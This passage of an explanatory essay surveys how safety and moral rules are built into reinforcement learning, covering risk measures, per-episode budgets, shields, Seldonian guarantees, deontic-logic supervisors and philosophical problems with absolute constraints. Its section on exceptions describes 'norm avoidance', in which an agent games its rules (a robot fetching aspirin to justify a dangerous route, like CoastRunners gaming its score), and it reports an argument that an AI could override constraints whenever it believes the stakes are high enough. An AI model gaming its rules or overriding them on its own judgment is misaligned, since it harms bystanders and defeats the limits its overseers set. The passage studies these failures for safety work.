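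Small probabilities are also hard to check. If a policy completes n test episodes without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 300 clean episodes, and below one in a million takes 3 million. Building the constraint directly into the optimisation problem is no easier. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that this requires the probability distribution behind the data, which developers often don't have.

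Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard risk measure in finance, is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes. With α = 0.1, robots B and C both have a CVaR of 40, because the worst tenth of C's days includes some with no close passes. With α = 0.05, B stays at 40 and C rises to 80. So C looks worse than B only if the developer chooses a small enough α.

Estimating CVaR requires knowing the shape of the tail, where data are scarcest. Kim and Oh note that estimating it from samples takes a lot of computation, so they assume that the total cost follows a normal distribution, as other researchers commonly do. For α = 0.1, the formula is then

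CVaR = μ + 1.755σ,

where μ is the mean cost and σ its standard deviation. Robot B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, so the formula gives 25 when the true value is 40. A developer who used it to enforce a limit of 30 would approve robot B.

Kim and Oh tested their method on navigation tasks with several simulated robots and a real Clearpath Jackal. They report that it satisfied the constraints in every experiment and performed 1.93 times as well as the methods they compared it with. The assumption of a normal distribution may therefore be good enough when costs build up gradually, but it is much less plausible for rare disasters. Kushwaha and colleagues add that risk measures such as CVaR often don't fit the linear structure of a CMDP, so developers can't simply rely on the duality theorem behind the Lagrangian method.

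### A budget for every episode

A stricter constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode. Mathematicians say such a constraint holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99 percent success rate may not be enough.

Sauté is short for "safety augmented". The agent starts each episode with a budget equal to the limit, and every cost reduces it. In the undiscounted form used in the experiments,

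z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t,

where z is the remaining budget and c_t is the cost at step t. The method makes two changes to the environment:

1. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, so the agent can act more carefully as it runs out.
2. If the budget falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty.

With an infinite penalty, even a tiny probability of overspending makes a policy's expected result infinitely bad. Any policy with a finite expected result must therefore stay within budget with probability one. This approach works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the environment.

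The proof assumes that at least one policy is certain to stay within the budget. The delivery robot, with a budget of 4 close passes a day, meets this assumption only if it can stop delivering after its fourth close pass. The slow route has a 0.01 probability of a close pass on each trip, so a robot that took it all day would still exceed 4 on about one day in 290.

Sauté RL doesn't need a model of how the environment behaves, but it needs a correct cost at every step, including after deployment, because the policy uses the remaining budget to choose its actions. If the robot's sensor misses half the close passes on the fast route, the robot will keep taking that route after the true budget has run out.

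A computer can't train with an infinite penalty either, so Sootla and colleagues replace it with a large number n. In theory, the optimal value approaches the one for an infinite penalty as n grows. In practice, raising n to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some reappeared when n was 10,000 or 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

In most experiments, each agent was trained five times and the policies were tested on 100 episodes each. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, every Sauté episode stayed within budget, while Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some. But 100 episodes without a violation are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent, so the claim that Sauté stays within budget with probability one rests on the theory, not the test. In Safety Gym, which has dozens of state variables, a few Sauté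 episodes exceeded the budget. The average-based methods exceeded it regularly, although they had better average task results.

Sootla and colleagues set the budget in these experiments to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so such an agent would have met the same limit on average.

The double pendulum experiment shows that averages can mislead even in a deterministic environment. CPO and the Lagrangian method learned to sacrifice safety for the task from some starting positions and to do the reverse from others. The average stayed within the limit, but some episodes looked much like those of an unconstrained agent. A PID controller for the multiplier made training more stable but did not change the final result much, because it still targeted the average. Constraining CVaR at α = 0.01 came closer in Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task.

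Because the budget is only the starting value of z, an operator can tighten it without retraining. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few episodes went over budget. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better. Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues haven't extended it to several constraints at once.

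### The Craftax study

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much the choice between an average and a per-episode target matters. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores levels that the program generates at random. They defined three dilemmas in which breaking a rule was meant to earn more points:

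- In No Killing, the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails. They are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, the agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

One training method subtracted 10 points for each violation, and some versions also ended the episode after the first or fourth violation. Another maximised a weighted sum of the game score and the violation penalty, with five different weights. The Lagrangian method allowed an average of up to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode.

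The remaining method gave the agent a budget of k violations in each episode. If R is the game score of an episode and v is its number of violations, the agent maximised the average of

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v))·R − ρv,

where σ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1, and ρ is a small charge for each violation. With k = 1 and ρ = 1, an episode with a score of 34 is worth 34 if the agent kills nothing and 32.9 if it kills once. If it kills twice, the switch closes and the episode is worth −1.9. Good episodes can't make up for this, because the method calculates u for each episode before averaging. This is still a strong incentive and not a guarantee, since the agent can lose an episode's score and carry on.

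Singh and colleagues trained every configuration from three random seeds, for 183 runs of a billion steps each. They then tested all the agents under the same conditions, with no penalties and no early endings, and collected about 2,400 complete episodes for each setting of each method.

Mean return and mean violations couldn't separate the methods, because both are weighted sums of visit frequencies, the variables used to write a CMDP as a linear program. An agent trained on some weighted sum of return and violations, or a mixture of such agents, can do at least as well on both averages as any per-episode agent. If a per-episode method had beaten all the others on these averages, that would have suggested the others were badly tuned. As expected, all four methods fell along the same curve.

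The differences appeared in the individual episodes. For No Killing, Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar returns:

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

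In 2,400 episodes, these percentages amount to about 10, 31 and 331 episodes over budget. The per-episode agent never killed three times.

The weighted-sum agent's tail is longer partly because it killed more often, about 3.0 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.6 for the Lagrangian agent and 1.7 for the per-episode one. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted sum because that agent has a higher return, but along the shared curve, a higher return comes with more violations. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer, and it shows a real but small difference.

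The per-episode agent could also see its running totals of score and penalties. To check whether this extra information explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to a weighted-sum agent. At a return of 32.5, that agent averaged 1.12 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-sum agent at a return of 32.9. The improvement therefore seems to come from the objective rather than the extra information.

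On Sustainability, the gap was much larger. At a mean return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10 percent of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55 percent. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent 3.73. However, one seed collapsed, and the penalty for using the budget was almost as large as the points gained from an extra violation, so the agent had little reason to use its budget. Proportional Force did not test the constraint, because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance.

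Obeying the rules strictly lowered the return on No Killing by about 16 percent, whichever method enforced them. The unconstrained agent scored about 37, and the strictest agents scored around 31. With a budget of one killing, the per-episode agent scored 2.9 points less than the unconstrained agent and the comparable Lagrangian agent 2.7 less, a difference well within the uncertainty. Allowing two or four killings didn't raise the return further, apparently because most of the benefit came from the first killing.

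The study is a preprint based on one game with handwritten rules. The rule on force depends only on distance, so shooting a distant archer who is already attacking would count as a violation. Singh and colleagues leave a comparison with a method like Sauté RL to future work. Their results support measuring violations episode by episode but don't show how large the difference would be in a system that people use.

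### Shields

Some limits have to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motor torque, which can cause permanent damage if it exceeds the limit even once. Developers often enforce such limits with a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions whatever the policy has learned.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield before training starts. The developer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The developer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in those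 states.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if unsafe. Either way, it blocks unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards, which neither the Lagrangian method nor Sauté RL can guarantee. It also interferes as little as possible, so the agent can still learn anything the rule permits.

Planning ahead is the difficult part. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Suppose the car moves as many squares per step as its speed, and braking lowers the speed by 1 before each move. A car braking from a speed of 3 moves two squares, then one, then stops, so the shield must make it brake when three squares remain.

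Now suppose the road is icy and braking lowers the speed only on every other step. The car moves three squares, then two, two, one and one, so it needs nine squares to stop. A shield that assumes a dry road would let it go over the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the model to be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment might do. A shield that allows for ice prevents the fall, but it makes the car brake nine squares from the edge even on dry days.

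The delivery robot has the same problem with pedestrians. If the model allows them to step out at any speed, the robot can never leave the depot. If the model caps their speed at 2 metres a second, the guarantee fails when a child runs.

A shield designed to act on the current state can also fail when its information arrives late. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested them in a driving simulator. He also tested probabilistic shields on simulated automated parking.

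More recently, researchers have tried to learn the model from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that most shields assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom realistic. Their shield uses ranges of possible probabilities and assumes the worst ones. If the developer knows only that the probability of a close pass on the slow route lies between 0.005 and 0.02, the shield would assume 0.02. They prove that it permits exactly the policies that are safe in this worst case. They combine it with methods that learn the ranges from samples and guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the true probabilities lie within them.

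When the developer doesn't know the environment, even a shield provides only a statistical guarantee. This is weaker than the original guarantee because the shield only has to satisfy the rule with some chosen probability, and the estimated ranges may be wrong.

### Guarantees from data

Some algorithms start from the statistical problem instead. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call these algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a probability δ. If D is the training data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm produces from it, the algorithm must satisfy

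**P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.**

The probability is over the datasets the developer could have collected. With δ = 0.05, if the developer repeated the whole process many times with fresh data, at most 5 percent of the attempts would produce an unacceptable solution. The 5 percent refers to these attempts, not to the share of episodes in which a solution causes harm.

In the regression version, the algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a promising solution and the other to test whether that solution is safe. If the test can't establish safety with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found", whereas an ordinary algorithm always returns a solution, however little data it has.

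For the delivery robot, such a test could require 95 percent confidence that the average is at most 0.04 close passes a trip. One standard method, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with δ = 0.05, to the rate measured over n test trips. A policy with a measured rate of 0.03 needs about 15,000 trips to pass, and one with a measured rate of 0.01 needs about 1,700. The policy that takes the fast route on one trip in three has a true rate of exactly 0.04, so it would pass at most 5 percent of the time, however many trips it made, and the developer has to aim well below the limit to get a policy approved.

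For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues used data from an existing policy and required that the new policy cause no more harm on average than the existing one. They tested this on insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, in a detailed simulation of human metabolism. The policy decided how much insulin a person should inject before a meal. They measured harm by how much low blood sugar occurred in each one-day episode, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels.

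Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint often returned such policies, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure probability of up to about 1.5 percent.

This guarantee comes with high confidence, but it covers only how the new policy compares with the existing treatment on average. A new policy could satisfy it and still cause a dangerous day, and if the existing treatment is poor, the new one may be just as poor. The guarantee also assumes that the data represent the situation in which people will use the policy. If the patient falls ill or starts exercising more, the old data may no longer apply. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they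 rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is finite. They also say that the framework doesn't address harms that the user never considered.

They present the insulin experiment as a proof of principle and warn against using its policies as they stand. Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported that the group wasn't ready to test the algorithm on real people.

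### When an average limit is the right one

An average limit is appropriate when only the long-run total matters. Singh and colleagues give the examples of power and bandwidth budgets, where the system can offset overuse in one episode by using less in the next. A per-episode limit would then restrict the system for no benefit.

They argue that ethical harms are different because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. That is true, but it doesn't always favour a per-episode budget. An agent that kills one cow in every episode stays within a budget of one. An agent that kills three cows in one episode out of ten and none in the rest exceeds it. Over ten episodes, the compliant agent kills ten cows and the other kills three.

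Per-episode limits are most useful when harms add up in the same person or system. Nine days without a dose don't protect a patient who receives ten times the safe dose on another day. If each episode is one patient's treatment, a per-episode limit protects every patient, while an average limit allows severe harm to a few as long as the rest do well.

Anyone who sets a per-episode budget also has to decide what an episode is. If the delivery robot may cause one close pass per trip, it can cause 100 in a day of 100 trips without breaking the rule. Adding an average limit of 0.04 per trip would prevent this from happening regularly, and a daily budget would prevent it on any single day.

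## Can moral rules be written as constraints?

A constraint looks something like a duty. When a company penalises its delivery robot for close passes, a valuable enough parcel always justifies one. If the company limits the number of close passes instead, the robot may not exceed that limit, whatever its parcels are worth. Many people think of moral duties in the same way, holding for example that a judge may not punish someone she knows to be innocent, however much good it would do. Philosophers call theories with such duties deontological and contrast them with consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results.

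But a CMDP limits a total, and most duties aren't limits on totals.

### Side constraints

Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a mob is about to kill people and burn buildings in part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows is innocent. That would violate one person's rights but prevent many violations by others. Anyone whose goal is to minimise violations should do it, and Nozick called this goal a "utilitarianism of rights". He instead saw rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do regardless of the total number of violations.

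A limit on expected cost permits the trade that Nozick rejected. Suppose the robot reaches a gate where a pedestrian is standing. It can push past, which counts as one close pass, or go round by a school, where it would make three close passes on average. Pushing past lowers the expected total by two, and a tight enough limit makes it compulsory. Counting only the robot's own close passes doesn't help. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a constraint against lying forbids one lie now even if that lie is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong ones later.

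In one respect, a cap is even further from rights than the utilitarianism of rights is. The utilitarianism of rights aims to minimise violations, but a robot with a limit of 0.04 has no reason to go below it.

A shield that blocks pushing past people, regardless of what happens later, is much closer to what Nozick meant. At the gate, it would send the robot round by the school. A developer who wants side constraints has to accept that result and explain why one close pass that is certain to happen at the gate is forbidden when three probable ones by the school are not.

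### Where the threshold lies

Few people would obey a side constraint whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, counts Nozick among the absolutists but notes that Nozick nearly retracts his absolutism in a footnote. Threshold deontology, also known as moderate deontology, holds that a constraint binds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. Tyler Cook gives the example of a murder that would prevent a million comparable murders.

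Threshold deontology is a closer match for constrained training, because it also permits some violations and depends on a number. But its threshold is the amount of good needed to justify a violation, whereas the limit in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the amount of violation allowed without justification.

Suppose one delivery in a hundred is emergency medicine, for which taking the fast route adds 400 to the reward instead of the usual 4. With a limit of 0.04, the best policy sends all the medicine by the fast route and uses the rest of its allowance on ordinary parcels. About 33 of every hundred trips are then fast, and a threshold deontologist would object to the 32 that carry nothing urgent. If half of all deliveries were medicine, the same limit would allow only two thirds of the medicine to go by the fast route, and a threshold deontologist might object to that too.

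A large fixed penalty comes closest to the kind of duty that many deontologists accept, even though it looks the least like a duty of these methods. If each close pass carries a penalty of 1,000, the fast route adds 90 to the expected penalty. That is more than the fast route gains for an ordinary parcel but less than it gains for medicine, so the robot takes medicine the fast way and everything else the slow way.

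Threshold deontologists have difficulty saying where the threshold lies. If it is wrong to kill one person to save 999 but right to kill one to save 1,000, they have to explain why one more life makes the difference. They can answer that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness, but a developer has to enter a definite number. The philosopher Saul Smilansky has also argued that a theory with such thresholds is a form of pluralism, in which duties are one consideration among several, rather than deontology. Cook disagrees, but their dispute matters less to a developer than the number does. If a duty gives way once breaking it would prevent a known amount of harm, the reward can include a penalty of that size for breaking it.

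### Absolute rules under risk

An absolutist avoids choosing that number by holding that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such a theory still needs a number when people are unsure whether an act is one of those.

1. An absolutist theory forbids every act of some kind, such as killing an innocent person, however much good the act would do.
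2. People are hardly ever certain whether an act is of that kind. The theory therefore needs a rule for acts that have a probability p of being so.
3. If the rule forbids every act with p above zero, it forbids nearly everything.
4. If it forbids only acts with p equal to 1, it forbids almost nothing.
5. So the rule must have a threshold t somewhere in between.
6. Someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.
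7. But two acts can each be below t when the pair is above it. The theory then requires each act and forbids the two together.

Their example has two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier, and the theory permits this only if the skier means to kill. Suppose the threshold t is 5 percent and each skier has a 4 percent probability of being innocent. It is then right to shoot either one, but wrong to shoot both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 7.8 percent, which is above t.

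The robot has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the rule permits any trip with at most a 4 percent chance of a close pass. If each trip has a 4 percent risk and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one close pass is over 50 percent after 17 trips and about 98 percent after 100. To keep the chance at 4 percent for a whole day of 100 trips, each trip could have a risk of only about 0.04 percent. Even the slow route has a 1 percent risk, so the robot would have to stay at the depot.

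An average limit avoids the contradiction, because 0.04 close passes per trip is the same rule as 4 per hundred trips. But the rule is then no longer absolute, since the robot may cause more close passes if it makes more trips. By contrast, nobody thinks a judge who hears more cases may punish more innocent people.

### Replies to Jackson and Smith

Some absolutists would reject the second premise by appealing to the doctrine of double effect. On this view the absolute rule covers only intended harm, and people usually know what they intend. Huemer answers that someone may intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so whether the act breaks the rule is still a matter of probability. Narrowing the rule to people who want their victims to be innocent would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government, since he would be just as pleased if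 every inhabitant were a soldier. The doctrine is of little use for the robot anyway, because the robot's close passes are side effects and a cost function counts events regardless of intent.

Others keep the threshold t but apply it to whole sequences of acts. Huemer imagines a court system that convicts only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of t. Over millions of trials, it will still almost certainly punish somebody innocent, so this version of the rule forbids the system. The rule must also specify whose acts belong to the sequence. If other juries' verdicts count, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If only a juror's own verdicts count, someone who took a risk last year needs stronger evidence than a fellow juror who didn't. A company with fifty robots would likewise have to choose between a limit for each robot and a limit for the fleet.

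Aboodi (2008) argues in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that the threshold view escapes the dilemma if constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each of the two skiers then has a separate complaint, but nobody has a complaint about the combined risk. This approach suits the robot fairly well, and a CMDP could express it with one cost and one limit for each resident if the robot could tell residents apart. Someone who meets the robot every day at a 4 percent risk would face a cumulative risk of 98 percent over a hundred days and would have a strong objection.

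In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million civilians. With a threshold of 10 percent per person, the rule forbids the shot but allows the missile, because each civilian in the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 percent. A limit on individual risk therefore also needs a limit on total risk.

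Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from stochastic dominance. In his example, a man has tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above everything else and breaking one below everything else. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. When the probability of a promise is 0.5, painting is as likely as the game to be worth at least 20 and more likely to be worth at least 5, so it dominates. At 0.49, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. In the simplest cases, then, dominance sets the threshold at one half, without anyone having to choose it.

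This threshold is very permissive. It would let a judge sentence a defendant who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent, and it would let the robot take the fast route every time. Tarsney regards it as a minimum that deontologists may add to, but he concedes that varying the threshold with the seriousness of the wrong pushes them towards weighing expected costs.

In the skier case, he denies that the two shots need a joint verdict, because deontology applies to one choice at a time. He accepts the awkward consequence that, if a single bullet would hit both skiers, firing it is permissible only if the shooter could also have shot them separately. The reply also seems to fail for machines. The robot's hundred trips may be a hundred choices, but the company makes a single choice to deploy it, knowing that the policy will cause about four close passes a day.

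Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers the proposal that people should ignore very small probabilities and finds that it damages their ability to decide rationally. For example, the slow route's 1 percent risk is too large to ignore, but anyone could describe it as a hundred different accidents, each with a probability of 0.01 percent and therefore small enough to ignore.

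Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves part of the criticism correct. Suppose a theory gives a verdict on every act, judges each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and permits some risks but forbids others. Such a theory can't also treat morally equivalent acts alike, because permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one. This holds whether the theory sets its threshold on probability, expected value or variance. He argues that absolutism can survive if it compares the available acts, for instance by forbidding any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing.

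Huemer would give up absolutism. A violation that is sure to happen would count against an act with a finite weight W, which in reinforcement learning is a penalty. A violation with probability p would count with weight p × W, so small risks would matter less than large ones, and risks would add up consistently over a hundred trips.

### Norms in logic

Researchers who doubt that one number can express a moral rule have turned to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a driver at a red light, who may not proceed but may turn right if it is safe. A program's rules must specify that turning right counts as proceeding, so that the permission works as an exception to the ban, and that coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Neufeld uses a defeasible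 logic, in which a conclusion stands unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it.

A component called a normative supervisor applies the logic. At each step, it translates the agent's situation into a list of facts and adds the norms. A theorem prover then derives which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes those actions from the agent's options. If no actions remain, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the system of norms it violates and allows only those that violate the least.

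Neufeld also used the supervisor to penalise the agent during training. Besides its ordinary reward, the agent received a second reward of −1 whenever the prover could show that its action was forbidden, and 0 otherwise. One version of the agent maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards. The other considered only the actions with the best expected compliance with the norms, and chose among them by expected ordinary reward.

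Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, since doubling every penalty leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With the weighted sum, however, someone still has to find a large enough weight. The rules can be written in logic as side constraints, but training on them leads back to the utilitarianism of rights, because an "ethical" policy here is one that minimises the expected discounted total of violations. Such a policy would break a norm now to avoid breaking two soon afterwards.

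The experiments used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food while avoiding ghosts. After swallowing a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for 200 extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under these norms, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The small maze had 15 squares and one ghost, and the large maze had two ghosts. Neufeld tested each agent on 1,000 games. The table gives the results for the weighted-sum agent and for an agent trained without norms.

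| Norms in training | Supervisor during play | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts eaten | Large maze: games won | Large maze: ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 851 | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 142 | 91.9% | 34 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 43 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 1 | 90.4% | 21 |

In the small maze, training with the norms removed about five sixths of the violations. The supervisor alone removed all of them but made the agent play worse, because an agent that is stopped only when it reaches a prohibition can't plan around it. Neufeld compares it to a car that drives up to a private road and has to turn back because it may not enter. With both the training and the supervisor, the agent won the most games and ate only one ghost, by accident, when Pac-Man hit it at the moment of eating the pellet.

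The large maze added a conflict that the supervisor could not resolve, because Pac-Man was sometimes trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. Neufeld suggests that training helped because the agent learned to avoid some of these traps. The difference between 34 ghosts and 43 is small enough to be chance, but the drop to 21 with both methods probably isn't.

The version that put the norms strictly first did as well as the weighted sum in the small maze. In the large maze, it never moved, because staying still was the only way to be sure of not eating a ghost. Jackson and Smith predicted this paralysis for absolute rules. It also counts against Lee-Stronach's suggestion, if minimising wrongdoing means minimising its probability before anything else.

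Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The supervisor applied the exception immediately. The trained agent in the large maze could not learn it, because its inputs included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. After Neufeld split this count by colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An agent may therefore be unable to follow a clear rule if its inputs leave out a distinction the rule depends on.

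### Second-best duties and conflicts

Many moral rules apply only after another rule has been broken. Someone who breaks a promise should apologise, and a driver who hits a pedestrian should stop. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Neufeld's method has difficulty with them. Suppose a robot must wait at a crossing and, if it doesn't wait, must sound its horn. It can wait, cross with the horn or cross silently. Because it can do only one of these at a time, the duty to wait forbids both ways of crossing, and this strict prohibition overrides the weaker rule about the horn. Both ways of crossing therefore receive the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to sound its horn. If the breach happened at an earlier step and the robot has a record of it, an ordinary conditional rule is enough.

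This case is easier to handle with numbers. A developer can give the silent crossing a penalty of 2 and the noisy one a penalty of 1, and Neufeld suggests graded penalties for this reason. But the penalties leave out why the silent crossing is worse.

When norms conflict, the logic needs a ranking. A parent driving a dying child to hospital may break the speed limit, and if the duty to the child ranks higher, Neufeld's system treats the speeding as fully compliant. That seems right for a parent who couldn't have foreseen the emergency, but wrong for a courier who promised two customers the same delivery slot, because the courier created the conflict and should have an incentive not to do it again. Neufeld leaves open how to tell such cases apart. A CMDP has no such ranking, and if no policy meets all the limits, the problem has no solution.

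### Probabilities and arguments

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, include probabilities in their rules. A rule might require a robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. They keep such rules separate from the reward because some requirements are very hard to write as rewards. Their example is a home-care robot that should serve breakfast after the shower on most days, and give medicine after breakfast except on fasting days.

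Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the rule. It then goes through the states one at a time, keeps the actions that leave the probability of compliance high enough, and switches to the best of these if it raises the expected reward. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the rule and that no change in a single state can improve. A policy that differs in several states may still be better.

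They tested the algorithm on one problem with four states and one with six, both small enough to find the true optimum by checking every policy. The algorithm found the optimum in the four-state problem, but in the six-state problem it got stuck at a worse policy under both of the rules they tried. Allowing some random choices helped, but with the 0.85 rule the best setting reached the optimum in only 42 runs out of 100. The method also needs the transition probabilities, which the delivery company would have to estimate.

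Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that a threshold like 0.85 may look arbitrary, but answer that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a safety case for the whole system. Failure rates show what a robot can achieve, but whoever writes the safety case still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) focuses more on who supplies the rules. The thesis describes a pipeline in which several advisers, representing stakeholders such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, put forward arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat another. For example, "there is an emergency" defeats "no speeding", and is itself defeated by "the emergency is over". A reasoning program works out which arguments survive, and the result guides a reinforcement learning agent.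 People seldom have such arguments in a usable form, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. Alcaraz tested the parts separately, using simulated taxi tasks for the agent and several datasets for the extraction algorithm.

Exceptions also create loopholes. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as the boat in CoastRunners gamed its score. If robots carrying medicine may use the fast route, a robot could learn to collect a packet of aspirin before every trip. It could then always take the fast route without breaking a rule, and pedestrians would be no safer than if there were no rule.

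### Objectives, reasons and virtues

Some researchers, including Peter Vamplew and colleagues, think of ethics mainly as a problem of balancing several objectives rather than obeying constraints. Neufeld draws on their 2018 paper, *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem*. The robot's speed, its safety and its consideration for pedestrians each have their own return, and the aim of training is to find policies that nobody could improve on one count without making them worse on another. People can then see what each policy gives up before they choose one. With a CMDP, designers select one of these policies by fixing a limit in advance, often before anyone knows how much a slightly stricter limit would have lowered the other returns. But a list of good compromises doesn't show which considerations should never be compromised, and people wanted constraints to protect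 those considerations.

Reason-based approaches start from what counts for or against an act. Lee-Stronach uses a framework developed by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which a moral theory consists of the properties that matter in a situation and a ranking of them. Alcaraz's advisers work similarly. These approaches have the advantage that they preserve the reasons for an act. A cost function assigns 1 to a close pass whether the robot was saving two seconds or making way for an ambulance, but a record of reasons would distinguish the two. The developer still has to rank the reasons, including in combinations that nobody foresaw.

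Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, judges character. A considerate driver slows down for an old man who looks unsteady, even when the distance is legal and no rule mentions him. Constraints are weak in such cases because they cover only what the developer included. But consideration is hard to specify and harder to test. A developer would probably have to train it from examples of considerate behaviour, and an outsider could not check it against a published limit, as they can with the 0.04 limit.

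Even a perfect translation of duties into constraints might not produce a safe system. William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that acting morally and being safe for humans are separate properties, and that advanced AI governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe. Many duties concern only what an agent does itself, so a robot that drives past an injured pedestrian may have broken none of them. Threshold deontology has a more serious problem because it suspends its constraints when the stakes are very high. A powerful system that wrongly believed it could prevent a catastrophe would then have permission to do almost anything. D'Alessandro advises favouring safety where it conflicts with morality. For a developer, that could mean keeping a limit in force even where a good moral theory would allow an exception.

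## Can a system learn from people what counts as harm?

Neufeld could forbid Pac-Man to eat ghosts because the game registers every ghost he eats. Few harms are so easy to count. A delivery company can define a close pass as less than a metre and fit a sensor to measure it, but no sensor detects an insult or dangerous medical advice. A list of forbidden words doesn't reliably detect these either. If the list included "poison", a chatbot couldn't help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach, and it could still explain how to hurt someone using words that aren't on the list.

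Developers therefore often train the cost function on evidence from people. They can infer what people avoid from people's behaviour, or ask people to judge what a system has done.

### Inferring constraints from behaviour

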